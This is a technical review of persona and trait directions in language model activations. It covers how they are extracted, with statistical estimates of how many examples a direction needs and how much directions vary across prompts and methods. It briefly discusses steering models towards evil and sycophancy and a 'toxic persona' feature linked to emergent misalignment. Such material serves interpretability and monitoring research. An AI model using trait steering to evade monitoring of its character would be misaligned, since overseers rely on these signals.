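# Stability and interpretability of persona and trait directions in language model activations

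## What is a trait direction, and what would make one stable?

A trait direction is a direction in a language model's activations that researchers treat as tracking a personality-like trait, such as kindness, evil or conscientiousness. Since about 2023, researchers have extracted such directions from many models and used them to watch for changes in a model's character, to cause such changes, and to map the range of characters a model can play. Nearly all of this work concerns open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and much of it has appeared only as preprints.

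Long before researchers looked for trait directions in activations, psychologists had people rate themselves or others on lists of trait words and searched the ratings for a few underlying dimensions. The best known are the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and openness or intellect. Psychologists then spent decades checking whether the same dimensions appeared with other people, words and languages. Activation researchers use much of the same mathematics and face the same questions. They need to know whether a direction reappears when the samples, prompts, method or model change, and what justifies calling it "kindness".

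### Activations, layers and directions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector, partly using information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its values at a given layer are called activations, and most trait directions are directions in the space of these values. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the stream as a single space organised around meaningful directions. One can measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the current vector perpendicularly onto the feature's direction and taking the position along it.

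The idea that a concept can correspond to a direction is older than today's chat models. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the standard example, in which the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states a version in which the activation h is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

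If that were exactly true, we could isolate a trait by taking two sets of texts that differ only in that trait and subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other. But real texts always differ in other ways too. Cruel answers may also be shorter or more theatrical than kind ones, and the resulting vector includes whatever differs on average.

### The persona-vector recipe

In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this subtraction and called the result a persona vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises the work, and later papers that use the method restate its details.

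The researcher supplies a trait's name and a plain-language description. A language model then writes pairs of contrasting system prompts (the instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message) and questions likely to bring the trait out. For empathy, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used one prompt that asked for compassion and another that asked for detachment and only facts. A typical question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows a version with five variants of each prompt and 20 questions, giving 100 combinations for each side of the contrast.

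The model under study answers every question under every prompt. A second model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researcher keeps only answers that match the side of the contrast their prompt was meant to produce. The usual cut-off is 50, and some versions also discard incoherent text. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues checked this judge against human ratings. Filtering can leave one side of the contrast with no answers. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to produce evil answers, so there were none to use in the subtraction.

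Next comes the averaging. For each surviving answer, the researcher takes the activations at a given layer and averages them over the tokens of the response, so that one answer yields one vector. (Some studies average over the prompt instead, or take its last token.) The persona vector at that layer is the difference in means:

v = mean activation over trait-showing answers − mean activation over the opposite answers

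This produces one candidate direction per layer, so researchers must choose which to use. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used layers 16 and 20, citing Chen and colleagues' finding that steering works best in mid-to-late layers. *Persona Matters* used the layer about halfway up each model.

Researchers use the finished vector to measure a trait or to change the model's behaviour. In projection, they take the dot product of a new activation with v and treat a high value as a sign of the trait. In steering, they add a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text, h ← h + αv, and look for a change in behaviour. For example, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model divide 100 dollars with a partner who had no say in the split. The model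 gave away 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 with a coefficient of 3. Negative steering had weaker and more erratic effects, consistent with Chen and colleagues' observation that steering a model towards a trait works better than steering it away.

Coefficients from different papers are not comparable. Sun and Zhang added the raw difference vector, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescaled theirs to the typical length of the activations at that layer.

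Chen and colleagues mainly studied evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering with each of the three main vectors produced the expected behaviour. They also varied the system prompt from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the activation's projection onto the vector before the answer began predicted how much of the trait the answer would show.

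Further training on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, made the models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the vectors after training reversed the change but reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Adding the vectors during training limited the change, because the model no longer needed to move in that direction by itself, and did little harm to scores on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. The vectors also identified samples in a large collection of real conversations that would strengthen a trait if a model trained on them, including some that a language-model filter had missed.

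This is good evidence that the vectors are useful on two small models. It doesn't show whether a second team using its own prompts and questions would have found the same vectors, because more than one direction may steer and predict well.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose a model's residual stream had only three numbers. Two kind answers give the averaged activations (5, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 1), whose mean is (4, 3, 1). Two unkind answers give (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, −1), whose mean is (2, 1, 0). The difference in means is v = (2, 2, 1), and its length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

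Suppose a new answer has activation (3, 3, 0). Its dot product with v is 6 + 6 + 0 = 12, and dividing by the length of v gives a projection of 4. The mean of the kind answers projects to 5 and the mean of the unkind ones to 2, so the new answer lies two-thirds of the way from unkind to kind. Steering with α = 0.5 moves the activation to (4, 4, 0.5) and raises its projection to 5.5, above the kind mean.

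Suppose another researcher repeats the work with new questions and gets u = (2, 1, 2), also of length 3. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. Whether that counts as the same direction depends on what the direction is used for.

Intuition from three dimensions is a poor guide to how large a cosine is in activation space. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far from chance, even though the vectors are more than 70 degrees apart. But real activations are concentrated much more in some directions than others, so even unrelated traits can have sizeable cosines. Comparing a trait vector with those for other traits, or with vectors built from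 shuffled labels, is therefore a fairer test than comparing it with random directions.

### Other ways to get a direction

Regression finds a trait direction from graded scores, whereas the persona-vector recipe uses two opposed groups. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then recorded its activations while it answered other questions in character. They fitted each trait score s as s = w·a + b, where a is the activation, and used the weights w as the direction.

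*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a regression weight and a difference in means are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. The regression weight is a rule for computing a score from an activation, while the difference in means is a step from one activation to another. For example, the step (1, 1, 0) and the weights (1, 1, 0) have a cosine of 1. If the first coordinate is measured in units half as large, the step becomes (2, 1, 0), and the weights must become (0.5, 1, 0) to give the same scores. The cosine is now 0.8, though the model hasn't changed. So a cosine between directions from different methods depends on a choice of scale that few papers state.

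Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes in a set of vectors, ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied it to role vectors (each the mean activation of a model while it plays a given character) and, separately, to vectors for 240 traits. PCA doesn't use trait names, so a person has to label each axis by looking at what lies at its two ends.

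Factor analysis explains the correlations among many variables by a few unobserved factors. It models each variable as a weighted sum of the factors, with weights called loadings, plus a remainder specific to that variable. PCA does not separate out this remainder. Most applications to language models analyse behaviour. For example, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 propensities one at a time in open models, scored the effect on all the others, and found three clusters that accounted for about half of the variance.

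A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream (see the formulas in *No Matter Who You Are*, 2026), and researchers can steer with it like any other vector. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature found with an SAE in GPT-4o. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) identifies one feature for each of the Big Five personality traits.

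Psychologists compare factors from two samples by the congruence coefficient. For loadings x in one sample and y in the other, it is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

which is the formula for cosine similarity under another name. If "kind", "warm" and "organised" load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on a factor in one sample and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 in another, φ is 0.99. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as fair similarity and values of 0.95 or more as practical identity. What differs from the activation case is the content of the lists. A persona vector has one entry per coordinate of the residual stream, whereas a column of loadings has one entry per trait word. Two groups of people can rate the same words, and two language models can represent them, even if the models have residual streams of different widths.

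### Three meanings of "stable"

Calling a trait direction stable can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

Vector stability means that repeating the extraction with new questions or a new method gives nearly the same vector, so the cosine between old and new is near 1. Comparing vectors this way makes sense within one model at one layer and, with more caution, between a model and a further-trained version of it. It usually makes no sense between models that began training from different random weights, because nothing in training ties a given coordinate to a given meaning.

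Relational stability means that the relations among traits come back: "kind" lies close to "warm" and far from "organised", wherever the three may point. It can hold when vector stability fails completely. Take two models with three-dimensional activations and these trait directions:

| Trait | Model A | Model B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Warm | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 |
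| Organised | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Model B is model A with each coordinate moved one place along, so the cosines between traits are the same in both models. "Kind" and "warm" have a cosine of 0.8, and "organised" has a cosine of 0 with both. The last column alone would suggest that nothing had replicated. Different sets of vectors can therefore have the same cosines among them, but if every vector in a set replicates within the same model, all the cosines among them do too.

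Relational stability still depends on which changes to the activation space count as merely describing it differently. Yao and colleagues explain that rotating the whole space or rescaling it uniformly preserves cosines, but stretching it unevenly does not. For example, doubling the first coordinate of model A raises the cosine between "kind" and "warm" from 0.80 to 0.94. Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers must show that such geometry holds across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything beyond the one model they measured. This standard is hard to meet because few laboratories release several training runs of the same large model.

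Behavioural stability means that steering with the new vector changes the model's behaviour in the same way as steering with the old one. This can also hold when the vectors point in different directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at successive points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished chat model towards the trait, though less strongly than later vectors did.

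A claim that a direction has "the same effect" must also state how the effect is measured. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B towards forgiveness in several games and had a language model rate the answers. The ratings rose with the strength of steering. In the trust game, however, the steered model sent less money to a partner who had betrayed it, and explained the smaller sums as a careful way to rebuild confidence. A replication would therefore have found the expected effect if it recorded only the ratings, but the reverse if it counted the money.

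## How many examples does a direction need before it settles?

Two teams can use the same method, model and layer and still get different vectors, because each averages over its own finite set of examples. This sampling error depends on the number of examples and how much their activations vary, and a short calculation gives a usable estimate of it.

### The sampling error of a difference in means

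A team collects n pairs of texts, where one text in each pair shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. For pair i, the difference between the two texts' activations is dᵢ = m + eᵢ, where m is the average difference over infinitely many pairs of the same kind and eᵢ is the part specific to that pair, such as the effect of its topic or length. Over all such pairs, the errors eᵢ average to zero, and their mean squared length is the total variance T, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

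The extracted vector is the average of the differences, v = m + ē. Averaging n independent errors divides their mean squared length by n, so

expected |v|² = |m|² + T/n

A second team with its own pairs gets v′ = m + ē′. Its errors are independent of the first team's, so on average they add nothing to the dot product, and the expected value of v·v′ is just |m|². Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives

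cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + T/n) = 1 / (1 + T/(n|m|²))

This is an approximation, because it divides one expected value by another. It works best when the errors spread over many dimensions. The result depends only on n and r = T/|m|², the ratio of the scatter of single pairs to the squared length of their shared difference.

| Pairs per team | r = 3 | r = 15 | r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
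| 100 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

For two teams to agree at 0.95, each needs 19r pairs, which is 57 when r is 3 and 475 when r is 25.

The expression for |v|² also implies that smaller samples give longer vectors, and that the extra length is noise. With r = 25, a vector from 25 pairs is about 1.41 times as long as m, while one from 250 pairs is only about 1.05 times as long. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this pattern, finding that the raw difference between the two sides shrank as the number of contrasting examples grew, yet steering improved.

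*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that we can use to check the cosine formula. The researchers had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, including the poles of the Big Five, and extracted difference-in-means vectors from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. With eight stories per side, two independently extracted vectors typically had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. Those values imply an r between about 9 and 12.5. The formula then predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories per side, which matches the measured range.

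Given one new story from each side of a contrast, a typical eight-story vector ranked the pair correctly 81 to 93 per cent of the time. A direction can therefore pass a classification test with far fewer examples than a second team would need to reproduce it.

Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two sides separately for these comparisons, although they had written the stories in pairs with the same characters and situation on both sides. When they kept each story with its partner, much of the shared content cancelled in the subtraction, and the directions from two separate sets of 250 pairs agreed at about 0.99. That corresponds to an r of about 3, so matching the texts had roughly the same effect as quadrupling the sample.

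Some contrasts need far more examples than others, and mostly the same ones were slow to settle in all three models. Vectors settled slowly when the two sides used similar words. Altruism against egoism and truthfulness against lying were among the slowest 5 per cent in every model. A personality trait that shows more in people's choices than in their vocabulary may therefore need more examples than a trait with its own distinctive words.

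### A convergence study with overlapping samples

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured convergence for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each behaviour has a set of two-choice questions, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question, Braun filled in the answer that matched the behaviour, then the other answer, and took the difference between the two activations at layer 13.

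Braun used the average of 500 such differences as the reference vector for each behaviour, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. For most behaviours, the mean cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough.

But the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A subset's errors are therefore part of the reference's errors, which pulls the two vectors together. With n pairs in the subset and N in the reference, the overlap adds T/N to the expected dot product, and the formula becomes

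cosine ≈ √[(1 + r/N) / (1 + r/n)]

For r = 25, n = 100 and N = 500, this is √(1.05/1.25), or 0.92. At the same noise level, the cosine would be 1/√(1.25 × 1.05), or 0.87, if the 500 reference pairs were separate from the subset. It would be 0.80 between directions computed from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs in Braun's design implies an r of about 24. With that r, two teams that each collected their own 150 pairs would get directions with a cosine of only 0.86. With 250 pairs each, the number Braun used to build steering vectors, the cosine would be 0.91. Most behaviours did better than 0.95 in Braun's design, so for them these figures are roughly a lower limit. Both figures are far above chance, but it would be too optimistic to expect a cosine of 0.95 from a replication.

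The lengths of the individual differences give a second estimate of r. Braun found that a single difference was on average about twice as long as the final vector for the behaviours that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst. A single difference has an expected squared length of |m|² + T, so r is about 2² − 1 = 3 for the best behaviours and above 4² − 1 = 15 for the worst.

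### Why a settled vector can fail on individual cases

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and behaviours. It shares experiments with the thesis, so the two count as one body of evidence. For each behaviour, the researchers built vectors from 250 pairs, using seven types of prompt, and tested them on 500 new questions. They took the model's raw score for the answer matching the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and recorded whether steering raised or lowered the difference.

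On average steering raised it for every prompt type. In 29 to 43 per cent of individual cases, depending on the prompt type, it lowered it. For single behaviours the share ranged from 3 per cent to 50 per cent. (A lower score need not change the answer the model finally gives.)

A shortage of examples can't explain this. Braun and colleagues report that vectors built from 200 to 500 samples with the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99. The lengths in the thesis suggest somewhat lower agreement between fully separate samples, about 0.94 at 250 pairs for a behaviour with r = 15, but even then a larger sample would correct little.

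More examples reduce T/n, the uncertainty of the average, but don't change T, the scatter of individual cases. Suppose steering changes the score by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 and a bell-shaped spread. With 250 cases, the standard error of the average is 0.13, so the average is almost certainly positive. Yet the score moves the wrong way in about 31 per cent of cases, and that share would be the same with 10,000 cases. The effect can vary between cases because later layers can respond differently to the same added vector, depending on what else the activation contains.

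The scatter of the training differences gives some indication of how well a vector will steer. A single difference typically has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + r) with the true mean, which is 0.5 when r is 3 and 0.25 when r is 15. Braun and colleagues measured the average cosine between each difference and the final vector. Behaviours with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer cases where steering had the opposite effect. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector.

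Braun adds that the vectors for easily steered behaviours settle faster. Part of this follows from the algebra, because r determines both how closely single differences agree and how fast the vector converges. The link between either of these and successful steering is an empirical finding. Braun attributes it to some behaviours having no single direction in the model that a fixed vector could approximate. This is plausible but unproven, because the evidence is a correlation across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions in one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Braun also cites Tan and colleagues, who trace part of the variation to the model's preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

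Rapid settling isn't a reliable sign of a better vector either. When Braun placed an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and left the answer blank, ten pairs were enough for most behaviours' vectors to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference. These vectors steered no better overall than vectors that settled more slowly, although the test questions had filled-in answers, which may have favoured vectors built from prompts in that format. The vectors probably settled quickly because every pair repeats the contrast between the two instructions, which also means the average includes the effect of their particular wording.

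### Answers, questions, wordings and judges

The derivation assumed independent pairs, but in the persona-vector recipe many answers share a question, a system prompt and a judge, so they also share any quirks of that question, prompt or judge. A team can repeat the extraction with new answers to the old questions, new questions, new wordings of the system prompt, or a new judge. Each option measures a different source of uncertainty in the direction.

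A vector might be built from 20 questions with 10 answers each, again with r = 25. Differences between questions might account for 15 of the 25, and differences between answers to the same question for the other 10. Averaging divides the first part by the 20 questions and the second by the 200 answers, which leaves 15/20 + 10/200 = 0.80. If a second team built a vector the same way from 20 new questions, its cosine with the first would be 1/(1 + 0.80) = 0.56.

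Suppose the first team checks its direction by generating 200 new answers to the same 20 questions. Both of its vectors contain the same question errors, so their expected cosine is (1 + 0.75)/(1 + 0.80) = 0.97. The team would conclude that its direction is stable, even though another team's vector would be about 56 degrees away. If each team instead asked 200 different questions once each, which requires the same number of answers, the expected cosine between teams would rise to 0.89.

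Repeated calls to a model can add almost no evidence when the answers barely change. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) studied the cultural values that a system called JEV expressed under different personas. JEV's answers were nearly identical over 30 repeated calls, with an intraclass correlation of 0.997, where 1 means perfect repeatability. The study therefore treated its 12 matched persona profiles, not the calls, as the independent observations.

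The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws whole questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together, and rebuilds the vector, repeating this many times to see how much the vector varies. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) applied this method to prompts in an audit of chat systems. The effective sample was four prompts for one model setting and eight for others, and a bootstrap can't make up for so few clusters. Bootstrap samples also overlap with the original data, as Braun's subsets did, so it is easier to interpret the cosine between vectors built from two separate halves of the questions.

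*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) made such a split with speakers. It extracted emotion directions from a speech model using recordings of ten people, then built each direction separately from each half of the group. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other had 0.60. For "happy" the corresponding figures were 0.60 and 0.59. For these emotions, changing only the speakers moved the direction almost as much as changing both the speakers and the emotion. When all the directions were built from the same ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from the shared voices. Reusing the same questions for every trait could inflate the similarity between trait directions in the same way.

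System prompts are usually the scarcest unit to resample. A recipe with five variants on each side has only five wordings per side, however many answers the model produces, and a single language model with its own habits of phrasing may have written them all. Changing the type of prompt is a bigger change than rewording a prompt. The judge that filters the answers is another source of variation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats consistency across prompts as a property to measure for each judge. A team could test the judge's effect on a vector by repeating the filtering with a reworded judge prompt or a second judge. Studies that compare many traits can also resample the list of traits.

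Scherbakov and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much these choices add. Vectors from two separate sets of 500 story pairs, each mixing languages, genres and the two language models that wrote the stories, had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine was about 0.95 when one vector came from a single language and the other from all the other languages, and about 0.92 for the same comparison between genres. Vectors built from the two writing models' stories had a cosine of 0.87, although each model had supplied about 500 stories per side. At that sample size, sampling error accounts for less than 0.01 of the shortfall from 1, and more stories from either model would not remove the rest.

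## Does the direction change with the prompt or the extraction method?

Scherbakov and colleagues varied the language, genre and writer of their texts, but they computed every vector as a difference in means over short stories. Directions can change much more when researchers use a different kind of text to elicit the trait or a different method to compute the direction from activations.

### One trait elicited in three ways

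Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked mainly with the base version of OLMo-3-7B, which continues text and has not been further trained into a chat assistant. They built persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and used GPT-4.1-mini to score how strongly each answer showed the trait. Two people checked these scores by comparing pairs of answers, and each agreed with the scores in 91 per cent of comparisons. The check was easy, though, because each pair had one answer scored below 20 and one scored above 70.

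Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as malicious or principled and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation. For evil only, they also tried two other formats. In the dialogue format, the model read sample conversations in which Alex gave cruel or decent advice, then wrote Alex's next line in a new conversation. In the narration format, it read a few sample stories, then continued a neutral scenario as a story.

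The three evil vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another. Changing the judge from GPT-4.1-mini to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the same prompts, mattered far less. The old and new evil vectors had a cosine of 0.99 for descriptions, 0.98 for narration and 0.93 for dialogue.

Sampling error may explain part of the gap between formats. The share of answer pairs that passed the judge's filter was 72 per cent for descriptions, 28 per cent for narration and 14 per cent for dialogue. If each format started with 100 pairs, as in the study's main experiments, the dialogue vector rests on about 14. For two samples of different sizes, the formula for the expected cosine becomes

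cosine ≈ 1 / √[(1 + r/n₁)(1 + r/n₂)]

With r = 15, the cosine would be 0.73 between descriptions and narration, 0.63 between descriptions and dialogue, and 0.56 between narration and dialogue, even if all three formats shared one underlying direction. The underlying directions may therefore be closer than the measured cosines suggest. Comparing vectors from two halves of the answers within each format would show how much closer.

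Braun found a similar result in Llama 2-7B-Chat. When Braun kept the questions fixed and changed only the type of prompt, the resulting vectors had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Small samples can't explain these differences, because vectors built with the same type of prompt agreed almost perfectly. The highest cosines, 0.61 to 0.86, were between vectors from prompts that all included a filled-in answer and differed only in whether they added an instruction or worked examples. Vectors from prompts with a filled-in answer had little similarity to vectors from prompts that left it blank. Braun suggests this is because choosing an answer and continuing after one require different computations.

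Even so, behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy with the others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that vectors from different formats had broadly similar effects. Their results for evil, as changes in the judge's score on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
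| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three pooled | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Every change except the dialogue vector's effect on narration was statistically significant. The test format made more difference than the format used to build the vector. The description vector also produced less coherent answers, which the table doesn't show. At the same steering strength, its answers scored 56 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 71 for the other two vectors.

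The ranking of the formats depends on the judge model. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the dialogue vector had the weakest average effect. When DeepSeek did the filtering and scoring, the dialogue vector had the strongest average effect, although it had barely changed. The data therefore support the claim that all three formats work, but don't show which works best.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also classified the evil each vector produced according to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common type with every vector. The description vector produced more harm in response to a threatened ego than the others did, while the dialogue vector produced more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism.

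In Apertus-8B, a second open model, the cosines between vectors from different formats were again below 0.5, but the dialogue vector produced more sadism than the other vectors did. A format therefore doesn't bring out the same facet in every model. The facet labels are uncertain, because GPT-4.1 assigned them and the human check covered only 28 labelled cases, two of them for threatened ego.

*PERSONA* (2026) used different language models to write the contrasting prompts for Llama-3-8B and found that steering worked well with all of them. This is evidence that the effect on behaviour is stable across prompt writers, but it doesn't establish that the extracted vectors are similar.

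### Regression against greatest variance

Frising and Balcells varied how they calculated the directions. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters. For each character, the model rated 50 statements, ten for each of the Big Five, on a five-point scale and explained each rating. These explanations served as the character description that the model followed when answering ten general questions. The questions ranged from one about a difficult decision, which left room for personality, to one about the primary colours, which left almost none. Because the same model supplied both the scores and the activations, the directions track how the model represents these characters, not an independent measurement of them.

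Frising and Balcells used three sets of activations, taken at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the whole prompt, and averaged over the response. From each set they computed one direction by regression on the trait scores and another by singular value decomposition (SVD), which, like PCA, finds the direction of greatest variance without using the scores.

In layer 18, the SVD directions were nearly perpendicular to the regression directions at the last token, and other layers showed the same pattern. Regression directions for the same trait were reasonably similar across the three token positions, while SVD directions from different positions were nearly perpendicular. SVD also gave similar directions for different traits. This is expected because the activations come from the same characters for every trait, and SVD ignores the trait scores.

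The regression directions for different traits had small inner products, which Frising and Balcells read as a sign of several nearly independent trait axes. However, noisy directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, which weakens this evidence. The agreement across token positions is more informative, since pure noise would not produce it.

The regression also had far fewer data points than weights. Before fitting, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score. Ten ratings from 1 to 5 have only 41 possible totals, so each question had at most 41 points to determine 8,192 weights. Many different sets of weights fit such data equally well, so the resulting direction depends partly on how the software chooses among them (usually by taking the shortest vector).

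The directions carried over to new material, separating adjectives at opposite ends of each trait most clearly in the middle to late layers. Steering gave more mixed results. In the main test, the model chose five statements to describe itself from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. The regression direction from the whole prompt moved its choices steadily from one extreme to the other. The direction from the response worked less reliably, the one from the last token never produced a full reversal, and the SVD directions had no systematic effect. When the prompt also contained a character description, steering with the whole-prompt and response directions had no effect.

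### Three answers to three questions

A small example shows how sound methods can disagree this much. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = t + ℓ and x₂ = ℓ, where t is 1 for a kind answer and −1 for an unkind one, and ℓ is the answer's length relative to the average. A kind answer has activation (4, 3) if it is long (ℓ = 3) and (−2, −3) if it is short (ℓ = −3). An unkind answer has activation (2, 3) if it is long and (−4, −3) if it is short. Length is correlated noise here because it moves both coordinates together.

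Regression finds the weights that best predict t. Since t = x₁ − x₂, these are (1, −1). The second coordinate contains no information about kindness, but subtracting it cancels the effect of length on the first.

The difference in means shows how kind answers differ from unkind ones on average. The kind mean is (1, 0) and the unkind mean is (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0).

The direction of greatest variance is the one along which the answers differ most, whatever the reason. The two coordinates have variances of 10 and 9 and a covariance of 9, so this direction is about (0.73, 0.69). It accounts for 97 per cent of the variance and almost entirely represents length.

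| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Answers it sorts correctly | Effect of adding it on t | Effect of adding it on ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, (0.71, −0.71) | 4 of 4 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 2 of 4 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Greatest variance, (0.73, 0.69) | 2 of 4 | +0.04 | +0.69 |

The regression direction is the best detector, but adding it to an activation also makes the answer shorter. The difference in means changes only kindness, but it sorts these four answers no better than chance. The direction of greatest variance hardly affects kindness, and its cosine with the regression direction is 0.03. If the largest differences between Frising and Balcells' activations had little to do with the Big Five, that would explain both their near-perpendicular result and the failure of their SVD directions to steer.

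Multiplying the regression weights by the covariance matrix converts them back into the direction of the difference in means, here (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0). *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for concept directions in image models, includes a method of this kind as an alternative to interpreting the weights themselves, and credits it to Haufe and colleagues.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The difference in means recovers that vector exactly. PCA on the differences recovers nothing, because it normally subtracts the average difference first, which leaves only zeros when the differences are identical. SVD without that subtraction would return the right vector, so a paper that reports "the first component of the differences" needs to state whether the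 average was subtracted.

The methods can agree. Regression and the difference in means would give the same direction if the noise were equally strong in every direction. If the trait also caused more variation than anything else, the direction of greatest variance would match them too. Lu and colleagues found approximate agreement for role vectors. At the middle layer, the first principal component had a cosine above 0.71 with the contrast between the model's default assistant character and the average role. For other concepts, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 between these two kinds of direction.

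### Can a trait score be stable without being correct?

Most uses of a trait direction produce a score, which could stay the same even if the direction changed. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) propose Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), which they claim scores a model's Big Five traits more stably than questionnaires do.

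PVNI adds a neutral prompt to the usual contrasting pair. A judge's average scores for the trait-showing and opposite answers serve as two anchors, s₊ and s₋. The method then uses the mean activations h₊, h₋ and h₀ to find how far the neutral condition lies along the line between the other two:

c = (h₀ − h₋)·(h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|²

It limits c to the range from 0 to 1 and reports a final score of s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋), where s₋ and s₊ are the low and high anchors. For extraversion in Qwen 2.5-7B, the anchors were 15.0 and 75.5 and the final score was 42.9, so the neutral activations lay about 46 per cent of the way from the low end to the high end.

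Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two standard questionnaires and with open-ended questions scored by a judge. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten versions of the prompts for each kind of change. PVNI's scores had the smallest standard deviation in all 30 combinations of model, trait and kind of change. The margin was large for extraversion in Qwen, where the standard deviation was 2.5 for PVNI, 10.5 and 12.8 for the questionnaires, and 15.3 for the open-ended questions. For agreeableness in the same model, PVNI and the open-ended questions were nearly tied, at 0.68 and 0.69.

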